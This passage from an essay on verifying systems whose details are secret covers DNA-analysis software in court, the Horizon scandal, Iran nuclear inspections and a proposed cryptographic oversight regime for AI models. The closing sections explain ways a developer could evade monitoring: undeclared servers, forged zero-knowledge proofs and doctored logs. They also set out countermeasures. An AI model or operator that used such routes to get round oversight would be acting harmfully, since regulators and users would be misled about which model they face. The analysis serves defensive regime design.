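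Eighteen courts had already refused independent evaluation of TrueAllele's code. The Appellate Division gave this little weight because later courts had repeated an early Pennsylvania decision that relied on two studies Perlin had helped write. It called this line of authority a "house of cards". The eighteen decisions were not independent of one another, just as ten verifiers' checks are not independent if they all download the same program.

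The most important recent ruling favours the vendors. Bove (2026) wrote the ruling, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, for the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identity document, and TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion. The court held that the result was admissible without disclosure of the source code. Anderson's lawyers already had the algorithm, a log of code changes, and a chance to run the program themselves. Cybergenetics had also run five unrelated programs on the same data and obtained similar ratios.

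The New Jersey court asked what a defendant needs in order to challenge the software, while the federal court asked whether its method was testable and reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. The New Jersey judges also wanted to know whether computer scientists accepted the program, but Bove considered forensic DNA experts the relevant ones. In *Appellate Decisions*, Cybergenetics (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele, and nine appeals in which the court upheld its reliability.

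### What inspection found and what testing can show

New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011, ProPublica reports. The office successfully resisted requests for the code until 2016, when a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered it to let a defence expert examine the program. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* reports that the expert, Nathan Adams, found a hidden function that discarded data in some circumstances, contrary to the method the laboratory had described in court and in publications.

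To see why this matters, suppose that a program calculates a ratio for each of three places in the DNA and multiplies them. If the ratios are 10, 20 and 0.1, the result is

10 × 20 × 0.1 = 20.

The third place counts in the defendant's favour, so the result rises to 200 if the program drops it. Dropping a place with a ratio above 1 would help the defendant, but The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that the flaw tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

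Caproni later lifted the protective order at the request of ProPublica, a news organisation, which published the code. By then the laboratory had phased out the program. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, a defence lawyer said that everyone with an FST report could now find out "to what extent that was inaccurate". Under the protective order, most of those people would not have seen the details.

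Vendors such as Cybergenetics, in *Access to TrueAllele Software by Legal Teams*, reply that testing is a better way to find faults than reading code. They have some evidence, since the Appellate Division conceded that testing had revealed the errors in STRmix before anyone inspected its code. Two software experts had told that court, in a brief supporting disclosure, that one coding error affected 60 cases and required new ratios in 24, but a newspaper report that the court cited said the old and new ratios appeared to be the same. STRmix (2021), a statement by the program's developers, disputes several of the claims made about it in the case. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it had "relied on incorrect information" (Cybergenetics, *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code*, 2021). Four years later, New Jersey prosecutors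 accused one of the two experts of exaggerating the errors, and a trial judge refused to exclude STRmix evidence (Superior Court of New Jersey, *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*, 2025).

The vendors' argument is less convincing for FST, because outsiders learned of the hidden function only when Adams read the code.

Laboratories can test a program by mixing DNA from known people and counting how often the program includes an outsider or leaves out a contributor. The government presented 42 validation studies of TrueAllele in Anderson's case. One of them found a false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. Perlin had helped write seven of the eight studies that went through peer review, and Bove considered his involvement a matter for cross-examination.

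Such tests are good at showing whether a likelihood ratio points in the right direction, but less good at showing whether its size is correct. A laboratory can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. Testers can still check the size partially. If the model is right, the average ratio for people who did not contribute to a DNA mixture is 1, so no more than one in x of them should score x or higher. The limit on risk in an election audit follows from the same reasoning. A tester who compares a mixture with 27,000 outsiders should therefore expect at most about 27 ratios of 1,000 or more. No group of people is large enough to test a ratio of 11.5 trillion this way. Perlin put the chance of a false match in Anderson's case at one in 146 trillion, a figure that must depend on the model being right.

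Reading the code has limits too. A defence expert in Anderson's case cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele. Most could be harmless, and Bove dismissed the argument as speculation because nobody had linked the average to an actual fault. The expert had already seen some of the code in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*. The Markup reports that the defence in that case eventually won a copy it could run. The expert identified no specific fault at Anderson's hearing, which is some evidence in TrueAllele's favour, but he had less access than he wanted, and the protective order from *Ellis* still restricted what he could reveal. Bove noted that Anderson never asked the court to relax that order.

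### Whether trade secrets should count against a defendant

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise a privilege for trade secrets at all. Trade-secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from taking a company's work, and defendants are rarely competitors. Judges can still reject irrelevant requests and use protective orders to prevent leaks. A privilege on top of these safeguards may keep relevant evidence from someone whose liberty depends on it. Wexler also doubts that companies would stop developing forensic tools without the privilege. Tashea also argues against the privilege in *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, using Chubbs's case.

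Companies suing each other over software often have to show their code to the other side's experts, and giving a murder defendant less access is hard to justify. The Appellate Division pointed out that a model order for patent cases in northern California, where the sums at stake can be enormous, has no automatic financial penalty like the one Cybergenetics wanted.

The best argument for the vendors is that they face many defendants. If each inspection has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 inspections is

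1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39.

That is a serious risk for a company whose main asset is one program. Courts could reduce it by keeping the code on a secure computer where experts can run it and by letting later defendants use earlier findings. Cybergenetics now offers legal teams confidential access to its code, according to a press release on Police1. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about the terms of access. A court should set them because the company benefits if the inspection finds nothing.

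### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999, the British Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system now run by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and prosecutors accused the people who ran the branches of theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in such cases. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records before her trial.

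The law of evidence in England and Wales made such cases harder to defend. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. For Horizon, the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

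A group of 555 claimants finally obtained much of it in a civil case. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs could have caused the shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption, and it closed that April. One difficulty is that prosecutors use computer records in almost every case, and a full technical inquiry into each text message would overwhelm the courts. Marshall and colleagues' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021) had already proposed a two-stage approach. The party relying on a system would first disclose its known faults, error reports and security audits, and would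 have to prove the system reliable only if these raised doubts. That seems sensible, since Misra's lawyers would have learned more from a list of Horizon's known errors than from millions of lines of code.

### What a proof would have answered

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes a way to check decisions without disclosing the program behind them. An authority first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule, which fixes the rule without revealing it. For each person, it then commits to the data it used, announces the result, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces that result from those data. If the rule involves chance, the authority must also fix the random numbers in a way it cannot manipulate. A court can later order the authority to open the commitments, and the authority cannot substitute a different rule or different data.

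"Accountable Algorithms" defines procedural regularity as a guarantee that the authority applied the same rule to everyone and did not invent it after seeing a particular case. The paper argues that publishing code is not necessary for this guarantee, and is not sufficient either, because the published code may not be the code that ran. It does not claim that a regular procedure is necessarily a good one.

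This would have answered some of the defendants' questions. Upturn, an organisation that campaigns for fairness in the use of technology, told the court in Pickett's case that his version of TrueAllele was newer than the version in any of the validation studies. A commitment would settle which version a study tested and which one the laboratory ran. The developer in the running example must similarly show that the served model is the tested one. In the Horizon cases, if branches had kept a commitment to each day's accounts, later changes by Fujitsu would have been detectable. But Horizon's bugs were part of its software, so a proof that the software had run as written would still have passed verification, and might have made the false shortfalls look more credible in court.

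| What a defendant may ask | What a proof of correct execution can show |
|---|---|
| Was this the version that the studies tested? | Yes or no, if the laboratory committed to both |
| Did the analyst repeat the analysis until the ratio was high? | Only if the laboratory must record every run |
| Does the program follow the published method? | Only if someone independent wrote the statement to be proved from that method |
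| Is the method valid for this mixture? | Nothing |

The second question arises because analysts choose some settings, including the assumed number of contributors, and decide how often to run the program. A proof of the reported run would be valid no matter how many other runs the analyst made. If chance makes one run in ten come out unusually high, an analyst who runs the program ten times gets at least one such result with probability 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

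The third depends on who writes the rule. If New York's laboratory had committed to FST's actual code, the proofs would have covered the hidden function and passed. If an outsider had written the rule from the laboratory's publications, the laboratory could not have proved any result altered by that function, and the fault would have come to light without anyone reading the code.

No proof can answer the last question. Cybergenetics' slides compare nine methods on the data from Chubbs's case. Their ratios run from 10^4 to about 10^18, so the highest is more than 100 trillion times the lowest, yet each method could have come with a valid proof that a computer had followed it. This does not show that TrueAllele was wrong, because all nine methods pointed towards Chubbs and the simpler ones probably use less of the data.

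A method that is valid in general can also be wrong for a particular case. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page by an American association of criminal defence lawyers, describes a 2025 decision in which a federal judge excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. Relatives share much of their DNA, so comparing a defendant with an unrelated stranger can be misleading. The judge also found that the laboratory lacked some necessary capabilities and that the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed. The government appealed. A proof would have confirmed that the program had processed its inputs correctly, but what those inputs left out emerged only because the defendant had the right to question the laboratory.

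## Defending an inspection whose details are secret: the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015, American legislators had to decide whether to block a nuclear agreement with Iran that relied on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The agency had promised Iran to keep some of the arrangements secret, and the legislators could not order it to disclose them the way a court can order a software company to show its code to a defendant's expert.

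The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union offered to lift economic sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015) allowed Iran to enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent for 15 years. That is enough for a power station, but a weapon normally needs about 90 per cent. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of this uranium. For ten years it could install only 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main plant in Natanz. The agency confirmed that Iran had eliminated 98 per cent of its stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges before the sanctions ended in January 2016, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

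### What the inspectors could check

At sites that Iran had declared, inspectors could count and measure the material themselves. They could visit Natanz every day, and instruments measured the enrichment level between visits. Electronic seals recorded whether anyone had opened them. The agency would also monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its centrifuge rotors for 20. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would therefore have needed secret supplies of uranium and rotors, which would have given the agency more chances to detect the plant.

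A different procedure applied to suspected sites, which might be military bases. The agency first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran to respond. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access, and Iran could propose another way of settling the matter. If they had not agreed within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more days to carry it out:

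14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days.

Five votes were enough, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China. But the 24 days began only with the request for access, so the earlier exchange of questions and answers could add to the delay.

The parties published the agreement, so anyone could read these rules. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, received regular reports on Iran. The main findings of these reports usually became public, but the inspectors' detailed data and the arrangements for particular sites did not. The agency's model agreement for inspections forbids it to pass on what it learns, although the Board may receive what it needs. To publish even a summary of a country's nuclear material, the agency needs a decision by the Board and that country's consent.

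The agency has good reasons for this rule. Inspectors see commercial secrets. A centrifuge design could help another country build a bomb, and a plan of a military base could help someone attack the base. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, gave another reason after meeting American senators. The Hill's *Senators fume over secret Iran info* quotes him as saying that if he broke a promise of confidentiality, "No country would share information with us."

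Confidentiality cannot justify all the agency's reticence, though, because worldwide success rates would reveal no country's secrets. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) compares the agency's annual reports on its own performance worldwide. The report for 2000 showed that inspectors had fully met their goal for checking quantities at 88 per cent of 276 facilities with material usable in weapons. It also included an analysis of the failures, without naming the countries. The report for 2015 gave no such success rates. Heinonen, who once ran the agency's inspections, attributes some of the change to new inspection methods.

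### Who took the samples at Parchin

Parchin is a military complex near Tehran. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000, possibly to test explosives for a nuclear weapon, and asked for access in February 2012. Iran did not allow a visit for three and a half years. Meanwhile, satellite images showed changes to the main building's walls and roof, the demolition of five other structures and extensive scraping of the ground, according to the agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015).

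In July 2015 Iran and the agency agreed on a "road-map" for settling questions about past weapons work by the end of the year. Two arrangements attached to it were confidential, and one covered Parchin. *Cotton, Pompeo Urge Disclosure of Complete Iran Nuclear Deal*, from Senator Tom Cotton's office, reports that agency officials told two Republican legislators that neither Congress nor the public would see the two arrangements.

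In August the Associated Press reported that Iran would use its own inspectors at Parchin. The news agency removed some details from a later version of the story, drew heavy criticism, and then released a transcript of a draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *AP releases draft side deal between Iran and IAEA* (2015). Under the draft, published in Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* (2015), Iran would provide photographs, videos and environmental samples, including seven from inside one building. Iran would use its own equipment, which had to meet IAEA specifications, and put the samples in IAEA containers under IAEA seals. Two unnamed officials said the final text was no different.

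In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, Amano (2015) denied that he had handed nuclear inspections to Iran. He called the arrangements "technically sound" but said he had a legal duty not to publish them, as with hundreds of others. On 21 September, after the sampling, he said in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* (2015) that Iranians had swiped the surfaces while the agency monitored them. His deputy, Tero Varjoranta, mentioned about 40 earlier cases in which a country's own citizens had collected samples. Radio Zamaneh's *Nuclear agency approves sample protocols at Iranian site* reports that the agency's safeguards included video cameras and satellite tracking. The Times of Israel's *Iran* reports that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, insisted that no inspector had entered Parchin to take samples or supervise. These accounts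 are compatible if the agency watched only through cameras, though Najafi evidently did not count that as supervision.

Heinonen was the most prominent critic of the procedure. He knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had collected its own environmental samples for the investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015). Varjoranta's 40 cases may therefore have been poor precedents. Heinonen also argued that inspectors had to be physically present, as the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin a troubling precedent for inspections in Iran* reports. A person in the room can notice a drain or an unpainted corner outside the camera's view. Suppose the building work had left traces on only a tenth of the surfaces. Seven swipes at random spots would pick up at least one trace with probability

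1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52,

and an inspector who could look around for neglected corners might do much better.

In the agency's favour, it had confirmed where the samples came from, and its own experts analysed them. It concluded that the results did not support Iran's claim that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, because it found no traces of the compounds it would have expected after long storage. Iranians tampering with the samples would have had a reason to add those compounds, so their absence is evidence of honesty, but only modest evidence, because swiping freshly cleaned surfaces would also produce no traces. The agency wrote that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there, so the long delay probably did more harm than letting Iranians take the samples.

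Legislators also complained that Congress never received these two side agreements, although a law of May 2015 required the president to send it the nuclear agreement together with any side agreements. Secretary of State John Kerry testified that the administration had not seen their contents, but the negotiator Wendy Sherman then said that she had seen provisional versions, according to *Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial* (2015). Mike Pompeo, one of the two Republicans who had met the agency, told The Washington Times (2015) that he did not see how members could vote on an agreement without knowing its full scope. Ben Cardin, the senior Democrat on the Senate's foreign relations committee, did not need every document but thought the provisions on past weapons work would be useful.

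The White House (2015) replied that its nuclear experts were confident in the inspection plans and that it had briefed Congress in classified sessions. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a research institute, defended the agency by arguing that it had no right to share such information on its own initiative, whereas Iran could share its own. Both points are fair, but legislators still relied on experts who worked for the administration that wanted the deal. A former agency official told *The Hill* that the United States could have asked to see the documents (*Congress, Iran and ‘side deals’*).

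The agency could reasonably hide what its inspectors might learn about a military base. It had less reason to hide who would take the swab samples and how cameras would monitor the sampling, since it explained this in September without obvious harm. The explanation came too late for Congress, whose period for blocking the agreement had ended on 17 September.

### Letters, parties and polls

Citizens could not assess the inspections themselves, but many people who said they could took public positions on the agreement. USIP, a research institute funded by Congress, collected their open letters. Twenty-nine prominent scientists, including six Nobel laureates, supported the agreement, as did more than 70 specialists in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Thirty-six retired generals and admirals supported it, but 190 signed a letter against it. Opponents seem to have produced no comparable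 letter from nuclear scientists.

Someone who only counted retired officers would have sided with the opponents. The usual tests for trusting experts favour the scientists on whether instruments can detect secret enrichment, but not on whether lifting sanctions is wise. The scientists called the 24-day limit unprecedented and thought it would allow effective inspections for the activities of greatest concern. However, they wrote on 8 August and the specialists on 17 August, before the Associated Press published its report on Parchin, so neither group's signatures were evidence that the sampling procedure was sound. The Arms Control Association's *70-Plus Nuclear Nonproliferation Experts Announce Support for Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015) also shows that the association organised the specialists' letter while campaigning for the deal.

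Party leaders sent a simpler signal. In the Senate, all 54 Republicans and four Democrats, including Cardin, voted to move ahead with a resolution against the agreement, two votes short of the 60 they needed. In a September poll by the Pew Research Center, 42 per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of Republicans approved of the agreement.

The results also depended heavily on the question. Pew asked whether people approved of the recent agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, without describing it. The Washington Post and ABC News first explained that the deal would lift sanctions in exchange for Iran agreeing not to produce nuclear weapons, that international inspectors would monitor Iran's facilities, and that sanctions would return if Iran cheated. CNN asked in 2018 whether the United States should withdraw.

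| Poll | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2015 | 33% | 45% |
| Washington Post–ABC, July 2015 | 56% | 37% |
| Pew, September 2015 | 21% | 49% |
| Pew, spring 2018 | 32% | 40% |
| CNN, May 2018 (stay in or withdraw) | 63% | 29% |

A short description of the deal that mentioned inspectors may have won over many people, although it also mentioned the other terms. Even so, 64 per cent of respondents to the Washington Post–ABC poll were not confident that the deal would stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. In Pew's July poll, 54 per cent of those who had heard of the agreement had little or no confidence that the United States and international agencies could monitor Iran's compliance. Approval in Pew's polls fell that summer, but the drop cannot be attributed to Parchin because so much else was happening in the campaign over the deal.

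### Compliance without consent

The agency's reports from January 2016 to May 2018 showed that Iran kept to the main limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, and then corrected it. President Donald Trump had campaigned against the deal, yet his administration certified Iran's compliance in April 2017, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. He withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. The next day Amano confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

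These reports were better evidence about the agreed limits than about Iran's past. Inspectors later found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, apparently from work that ended many years earlier. But no one has shown that Iran secretly enriched uranium beyond the limits while the United States was in the deal. By that standard, the verification was technically adequate.

More than two years of favourable inspection reports had little visible effect on public opinion. Pew found almost the same level of approval as in July 2015. Most people in CNN's poll still wanted the United States to stay in the agreement. It failed because it never gained the consent of one of the two major parties, which won the 2016 election.

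Republicans may have objected to the deal's terms rather than its inspections. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, called the argument over the confidential texts a "red herring" from people who would never have supported the deal. Many Republicans had opposed it before they knew about the Parchin arrangement. They disliked its silence on Iran's missiles, the money Iran would gain from the end of sanctions, and the expiry of the main limits after 10 or 15 years. Proof that Iran was keeping those limits would not have answered the objection that they expired. Trump refused to certify the deal in October 2017, formally on the grounds that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. Scientists who urged Congress to stay in the deal replied that other issues, such as missiles, could be negotiated separately, according to Iran Watch's *Letter to Congress*.

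This explanation probably fits most Republican leaders, who would hardly have changed their votes if they had read the sampling procedure. It fits Cardin less well, and it doesn't explain why so many ordinary people doubted the monitoring. Trump also complained in 2018 that inspectors lacked an unqualified right to visit military sites. Secrecy probably did not end the deal, but it let opponents make an accusation that the agency could not fully answer while Congress was deciding. Publishing the sampling procedure in July would have removed that accusation. To last, the deal also needed terms that a new government would accept. A treaty on AI would need such terms too, however good its proofs.

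### Losing access after 2018

Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and ended the deal's extra monitoring in 2021. It later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and the agency estimated that it had about 440 kilograms of this material when Israel attacked in June 2025. The United States joined the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors have not been able to return to the bombed facilities since, according to a Reuters report of 19 November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr plant (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*).

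Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect it. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The public learned of this because Reuters saw a confidential report.

Rafael Grossi, who now heads the agency, told the UN Security Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran replied in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). Najafi, again speaking for Iran, argued that blaming the country for the interruption confused the victim with the aggressor (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections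 amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster).

This danger is real, though Iran has an obvious motive to exaggerate it. Anyone planning another attack would want to know where the uranium is, so Iran has to believe the agency can keep what it learns secret. Other governments want the agency to tell them whether the uranium is still there, but the agency has been unable to check for about 18 months.

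## Designing and judging a cryptographic oversight regime for AI

Nuclear inspectors check the plants a country has declared and look for any it has hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from an IAEA framework and divides the checking of AI in much the same way. A state would have to show that its declared large data centres run only permitted models, and that it has no undeclared ones. Cryptographic evidence helps mainly with the first task.

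Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence: security features built into AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Fully developed, each should be able to expose a violation without the others. A determined state could probably still get around the chips, devices and sensors, which need much more research, but the three sources that rely on people could start fairly soon. If each of those three had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would do so with probability

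1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 0.78.

The real figure would be lower, because a government that frightens whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

The scheme covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so inspectors can ignore universities and home computers. But Baker and colleagues concede that a powerful model might be dangerous even on a few machines.

### What exists and what it costs

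Proving which model wrote a reply now takes much less computation than it did. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model, and infeasible for large models. By November, FlashProve had cut the slowdown to less than 100 times. Pogorelec reports that committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. If a law required proofs for only one reply in 10,000, one commitment would be enough for roughly 160 billion replies. The computation required is therefore no longer a good reason to reject proofs for a sample of replies. FlashProve has competitors, including the system described in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026).

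A method that needs less computation, *TOPLOC*, records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as the model generates text. Another company that has the same model can check them with a fraction of the original computation. This suits models that anyone can download, but if a developer keeps its weights secret, no other company can run the check.

Claims about training are much harder to check. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but it has no independent technical means of checking the number a developer reports. Ansari finds the same gap in the United States and Britain. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes replacing this self-reporting with proofs. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones treaties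 would most need are the least developed: proofs of training, limits built into hardware, and chips that count their own computations.

Attestation is already in commercial use. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes a 2025 Google document on Google's private AI service, which admits a machine only if its attestation matches "internal reference values". Google keeps those values itself, so the check can protect users from an intruder but not from Google, and a regulator would need its own set.

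Researchers disagree about what to build first. One plan would restrict monitored chips to running approved models, which would make it possible to verify a pause in training. Checking training directly is harder but would allow some of it to continue. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that the first plan is useful but warns against devoting nearly all technical and political effort to it. A country that only wants to know whether the public is getting the tested model can avoid this dispute, because it would need to check the model's replies rather than its training.

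### Computing that nobody declared

A certificate for a declared chip provides no information about undeclared chips. The developer in the running example could serve its tested model from one data centre, with a valid proof for every reply, and sell an untested model from another data centre that it has not declared.

Hidden chips are a realistic worry. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to count as large-scale computing in Baker and colleagues' sense.

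Inspectors can look for such chips in sales records, electricity bills and infrared images of buildings that give off a lot of heat. Ansari also describes programs that recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, though only in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Even 95 per cent would produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 data centres are secretly training models, and that the program is right 95 per cent of the time about guilty and innocent sites alike. It flags 19 of the 20 and also 49 of the other 980, so only

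19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 28 per cent

of the flagged sites are guilty. Someone would have to visit all 68.

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat picks the route where detection is least likely. If a regime detects 99 per cent of violations on declared chips and 30 per cent on hidden ones, it will detect such a cheat about 30 per cent of the time. Spending money on better proofs would do little to raise that rate until the search for hidden chips improved.

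### The running example from start to finish

Suppose a parliament wants to regulate the developer and asks its AI agency to design the regime. The agency should start by writing down what it wants to establish, before it chooses any technology:

> Every answer the company gave the public in May came from the model, instructions and misuse filter that passed the government's test in March.

A proof about the weights cannot cover all of this, so the laboratory must hash the instructions and the filter along with the weights, and the agency must find other evidence that the company kept using them.

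The agency then publishes who set the rule. In this example, parliament voted that models must refuse to help make biological weapons, and the agency chose a pass mark of 99 refusals in 100 after a public consultation. The notice names the minister accountable for the agency and gives the date, two years away, when the rule expires unless parliament renews it. An expiry date forces a new vote even if nobody has noticed a failure. The agency must also be able to tighten the test sooner, since an attacker who keeps trying can get help from a model that refuses 99 times in 100.

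Publishing the test questions would let the developer train its model to pass them, and some of the questions might help an attacker. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, argues that outsiders should nevertheless be able to replay safety tests. Tang (2026) writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the tested system is the one they are using, or that the test transcript is complete. The agency could partly meet this demand by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its questions before the developer submits a model, and by releasing the less dangerous questions when it retires them. Critics could then judge whether the test had been serious, although only afterwards.

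Next, the agency lists the evidence and what each part relies on.

| Evidence | What it can expose | Who can check it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's signed certificate | A model that nobody tested | Anyone can compare the hashes | The laboratory |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of replies | A swapped model | Anyone can run the program; specialists can inspect the circuit | The circuit and the checking code |
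| Attestation from the servers | Changed instructions or a missing filter | Verifiers with the agency's approved list | The chip makers |
| Re-running another random sample | A swapped model, even if the circuit is faulty | Verifiers in a secured room | The verifiers' machines and the developer's log |
| Signed receipts for replies | Replies missing from the log | Any user, through an app | Users who report a mismatch |
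| Requests from disguised accounts | A filter that no longer works | The agency | The developer not recognising the accounts |
| Chip sales, electricity records and whistleblowers | Undeclared servers | Inspectors | Complete records and staff willing to speak |

The last column matters most when deciding what to add. Ten more proof-checking programs would all rely on the same circuit, but a single re-run on other machines would not use it.

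The agency appoints three verifiers for five-year terms and cannot dismiss them for what they find. A consumer association nominates one, the developers' association another, and a foreign regulator the third, so that each likely critic has a verifier it chose. Each verifier writes its own program, and a levy on all developers funds their pay.

Finally, the agency settles what happens after a check. Every month it publishes the number of replies drawn, failed and missing, along with each verifier's report. If one verifier reports a failure, the other two repeat the check within a day. If either confirms it, the head of the agency has two days to suspend the service or publish reasons for not doing so. The developer can appeal to a court within two weeks, but the service stays suspended during an appeal because the rule concerns biological weapons. A user who thinks she received a false reply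 can ask the same court to order the developer to open its commitments.

A flaw in the proof system itself needs different treatment, because announcing it at once would show others how to forge proofs. The agency could keep such a flaw secret for up to 30 days if it immediately told a parliamentary committee that included the opposition. Gabizon found a flaw of this kind in Zcash in March 2018, and users did not learn about it for more than eleven months.

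### Could a hidden fault produce a false certificate?

The agency can use software independence to test this design. For each program in turn, it can imagine that an intruder has replaced the program and ask whether an undetected fault there could lead to a false certificate that nobody could detect.

If the regime used only zero-knowledge proofs, a missing constraint like the one in Zcash's Orchard circuit would let a false proof pass in every correctly written checking program. Verifiers can catch such a proof by re-running replies, which means giving the tested model the same question and comparing the text. If a forged proof attributes a cheaper model's reply to the tested model, the two texts will normally differ.

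Suppose instead that the intruder makes the developer's log omit every reply from the cheaper model. The verifiers would then sample only genuine replies, and every re-run would match. The receipts guard against this. The developer signs each reply, and the user's app automatically checks that the reply appears in the published log. If it doesn't, the user can give the signed reply to the agency as evidence.

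A fault at the laboratory is more dangerous. If its software counts evasive answers as refusals, a model that should fail gets a genuine certificate, and all the later checks correctly confirm that the public is using that model. The only remedy is for a second laboratory to repeat the test with its own software. An agency that cannot afford this for every model should at least do it for a few chosen at random.

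So the design can be software-independent, but mostly because of receipts, repeated tests and re-runs that involve no advanced cryptography. Its errors can also be harder to undo than a false election result, which a hand count of paper ballots can correct. The agency can withdraw a false certificate, but it cannot take back an answer that has already helped someone build a weapon.

### Re-running a random sample elsewhere

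At the end of the month, the developer publishes a hash that fixes its log, and the agency rolls dice in public to choose 150 replies. Verifiers put the same questions to a copy of the tested model on their own machines. If 2 per cent of the replies in the log are false, the formula for detecting altered votes gives the probability of drawing at least one as

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95.

The developer will not want to give the verifiers its weights. Baker and colleagues recommend building small groups of computers that both sides can inspect and guard. The computers would sit in a room with no outside connection and report only whether each reply matched, which would protect both the weights and the users' questions.

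Two technical problems have made exact re-runs difficult. First, the model picks each word using a random draw. Sokolov notes that a third party cannot reproduce such a reply from the question alone, so the log must also record the random numbers. Second, different chips round numbers differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can simulate this rounding exactly. A verifier can therefore demand a perfect match without making the developer slow down its service.

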